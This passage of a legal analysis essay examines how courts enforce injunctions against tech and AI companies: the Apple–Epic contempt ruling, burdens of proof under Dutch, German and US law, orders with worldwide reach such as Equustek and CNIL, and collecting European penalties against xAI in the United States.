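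The restrictions made links unattractive to customers too. Apple allowed a "button" only if its background matched the page, which made it invisible. Anyone who followed a link first saw a full-screen warning, which employees discussed making "scarier" in internal messages. The judge found no evidence that any developer had chosen to use the links and pay the 27 percent. In April 2025, more than fifteen months after the injunction took effect, she held Apple in contempt and referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

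The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple in December 2025. It held that some of Apple's restrictions violated the injunction's wording, because a button users cannot see does not count as a button, and that a charge can be high enough to amount to a prohibition. It also held that a court may punish a company for violating an injunction's "spirit", because otherwise the company could invent a new evasion each time the judge banned the last one. But it overturned the judge's ban on any commission for outside purchases, because the ban did more than make Apple obey the original order.

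Apple argues that nobody should face contempt for conduct that an order does not mention. In its reply brief, Apple (2026) relied on a First Circuit decision under which an order must clearly forbid the precise conduct within its "four corners". Apple accepts that a judge can add to an injunction for the future. Epic answers that Apple's rule would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. The US government supports neither company but also rejects the order's "spirit" as the standard for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). The justices agreed on 30 June to hear this part of the case and set the argument for 11 January 2027, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The Next Web expects a ruling by June (*Supreme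 Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*).

Both sides have a point. A company should be able to tell what it must do by reading the order, particularly if the punishment may include a criminal referral. But fifteen months is a long time when companies replace their models every few months. If each evasion delays the claimant that long and the only consequence for the company is a new, slightly longer order, the company has little reason to comply with the first one.

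AI companies would have many opportunities for this kind of evasion. If an American court barred a company from offering a named image editor until the editor stopped undressing people, the company could relaunch the same model under another name. If Apple wins, the AI company might avoid contempt until the judge amended the order. A company ordered to let people correct false statements about themselves could build a form that took an hour to complete and required a passport.

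An order that describes a result is harder to evade than one that describes a method. The Apple injunction protected one method, the use of links, and Apple found other ways to keep developers from selling elsewhere. The Amsterdam ban describes the forbidden image, so a new undressing image of a Dutch resident violates its terms however the user obtained it. Such an order should remain enforceable even if the Supreme Court adopts Apple's rule. Lawyers can further reduce the risk of evasion by defining the product by what it does instead of by its brand name, and by asking the judge to allow quick amendments.

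### Who has to prove the breach

In the Netherlands, a company that breaks the order automatically owes the penalty payment, provided that the claimant has formally served the judgment on the company. The claimant counts the breaches and sends a bailiff to collect. A company that disagrees must go to court to stop the collection, but the claimant still has to prove the breach. Dutch judges read a ban in light of its purpose and apply a broadly worded ban only to conduct that it covers beyond serious doubt. A company can also ask the court to lift or reduce the penalty if compliance proves impossible, which would give xAI another chance to argue that no filter is perfect.

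A Dutch claimant loses the right to each penalty six months after it falls due unless the claimant interrupts that period, for example with a written demand. If Grok broke the Amsterdam ban in April 2026 and Offlimits made no demand, the right to those penalties had lapsed by the end of October. A claimant who ran one large test a year would therefore lose about half of what they could have collected.

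A German claimant who asks for a fine has to prove the breach in full, even if an affidavit was enough to obtain the order. Campact, for example, won its injunction against xAI on provisional evidence but would need full proof that Grok had repeated the claim. It would normally start with a dated screenshot showing the exact prompt. To establish fault, German courts generally expect the company to explain its precautions, because an outsider can hardly know how it organises its filters.

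In the United States, a claimant must prove civil contempt by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one. The Ninth Circuit defines contempt as failing to take "all reasonable steps within the party's power" to obey a specific and definite order. The court has long accepted substantial compliance as a defence, so a few technical violations need not count against a company that made every reasonable effort. A chatbot company with an excellent filter could therefore avoid a contempt finding over a rare failure. But good faith helps only if the company also read the order reasonably, and the Ninth Circuit held that Apple had not.

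The American defence makes an absolute ban less strict in much the same way as the German fault requirement. The Dutch system is simpler for the claimant, since the forbidden output alone can trigger the penalty. This helps a small foundation with no access to xAI's files, but it is harder on a company whose filter rarely fails.

### Orders that reach beyond the border

Courts disagree about whether they may order an internet company to act outside their own country. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a small Canadian maker of network equipment had won orders against a former distributor that was selling copies of its product. The distributor ignored the orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages from its Canadian search results, but the distributor moved the material to new addresses, and foreign customers could still find it. The Supreme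 Court of Canada ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from its results worldwide, reasoning that a ban limited to Canada would not stop the harm.

Google then asked a federal court in California for protection from the Canadian order. The court held the order unenforceable in the United States because American law shields search engines from liability for other people's content. A Canadian judge still refused to lift the order, since nothing in the American ruling required Google to show the websites. Google has offices and customers in Canada, so the Canadian courts had leverage over it regardless of the American ruling.

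The EU Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019). The French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing certain search results about individuals from its European sites but not from its other sites. The court held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the results across the EU and effectively prevent European users from reaching them through foreign versions, or at least seriously discourage them. But the court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

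These rulings fit chatbots imperfectly. A search engine can hide a link in one region and show it in another, and an output filter can likewise block a chatbot's answer in only one region, but a change to the weights affects every user of that model. An order to retrain therefore has worldwide effect in practice unless the company keeps a separate model for one country, so a judge who wants to respect other countries' laws has a reason to prefer a filter.

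American injunctions are also limited in whom they can protect. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts should ordinarily give complete relief only to the parties who sued. Apple complains that Epic's injunction protects millions of developers, although only about 100 used Epic's own store at the time of trial. The Ninth Circuit let the injunction stand, partly because the case concerned competition, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling. Someone who sues over a chatbot's false statement will find it harder to argue that an injunction must protect everyone else too.

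### Collecting a European judgment in the United States

If a company ignores an order, the court can take only the assets within its reach. The Amsterdam District Court lists addresses in California for xAI, Texas for X Corp. and Dublin for X Internet Unlimited Company. The order would be easiest to enforce against the Dublin company, because EU member states enforce one another's civil judgments. But under EU law, Ireland would collect a Dutch penalty only after a Dutch court had fixed the final amount, so Offlimits could not rely on its own count of the breaches to collect there.

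Collecting from xAI in California would be harder. California's statute for enforcing foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. A German fine under section 890 goes to the German state, so the exclusion would almost certainly cover it. A Dutch penalty payment goes to the claimant, which gives Offlimits a better argument. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion did not cover a French *astreinte* of €2 million over copied photographs of Picasso's works. The parties were still litigating over that judgment in 2022. xAI could also object that the Amsterdam order is provisional, because the statute requires a final and conclusive judgment.

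The statute also covers only orders to pay money. An American court would not normally enforce the ban itself, and a ban on speech would face the same First Amendment objections as one issued by an American judge.

Defamation claimants face an additional barrier in the SPEECH Act of 2010. American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or the defendant would also have lost in an American court. If the defendant provided an online service, the judgment must also be consistent with Section 230. The Hamburg court issued Campact's injunction without a hearing and counted xAI's lack of evidence against the company. An American claimant would ordinarily have had to prove that the statement was false and that the company was at fault. Campact would therefore probably fail to get the injunction enforced in the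 United States, and it might have to pay xAI's legal fees.

Enforcing a European order therefore depends on what the company has in Europe, such as subsidiaries, bank accounts, advertising income and subscribers. Google has a lot there, so the Munich publishers have little need to go to an American court. The operator of a small undressing app on another continent, with no European office or bank account, could ignore the same order with few consequences.
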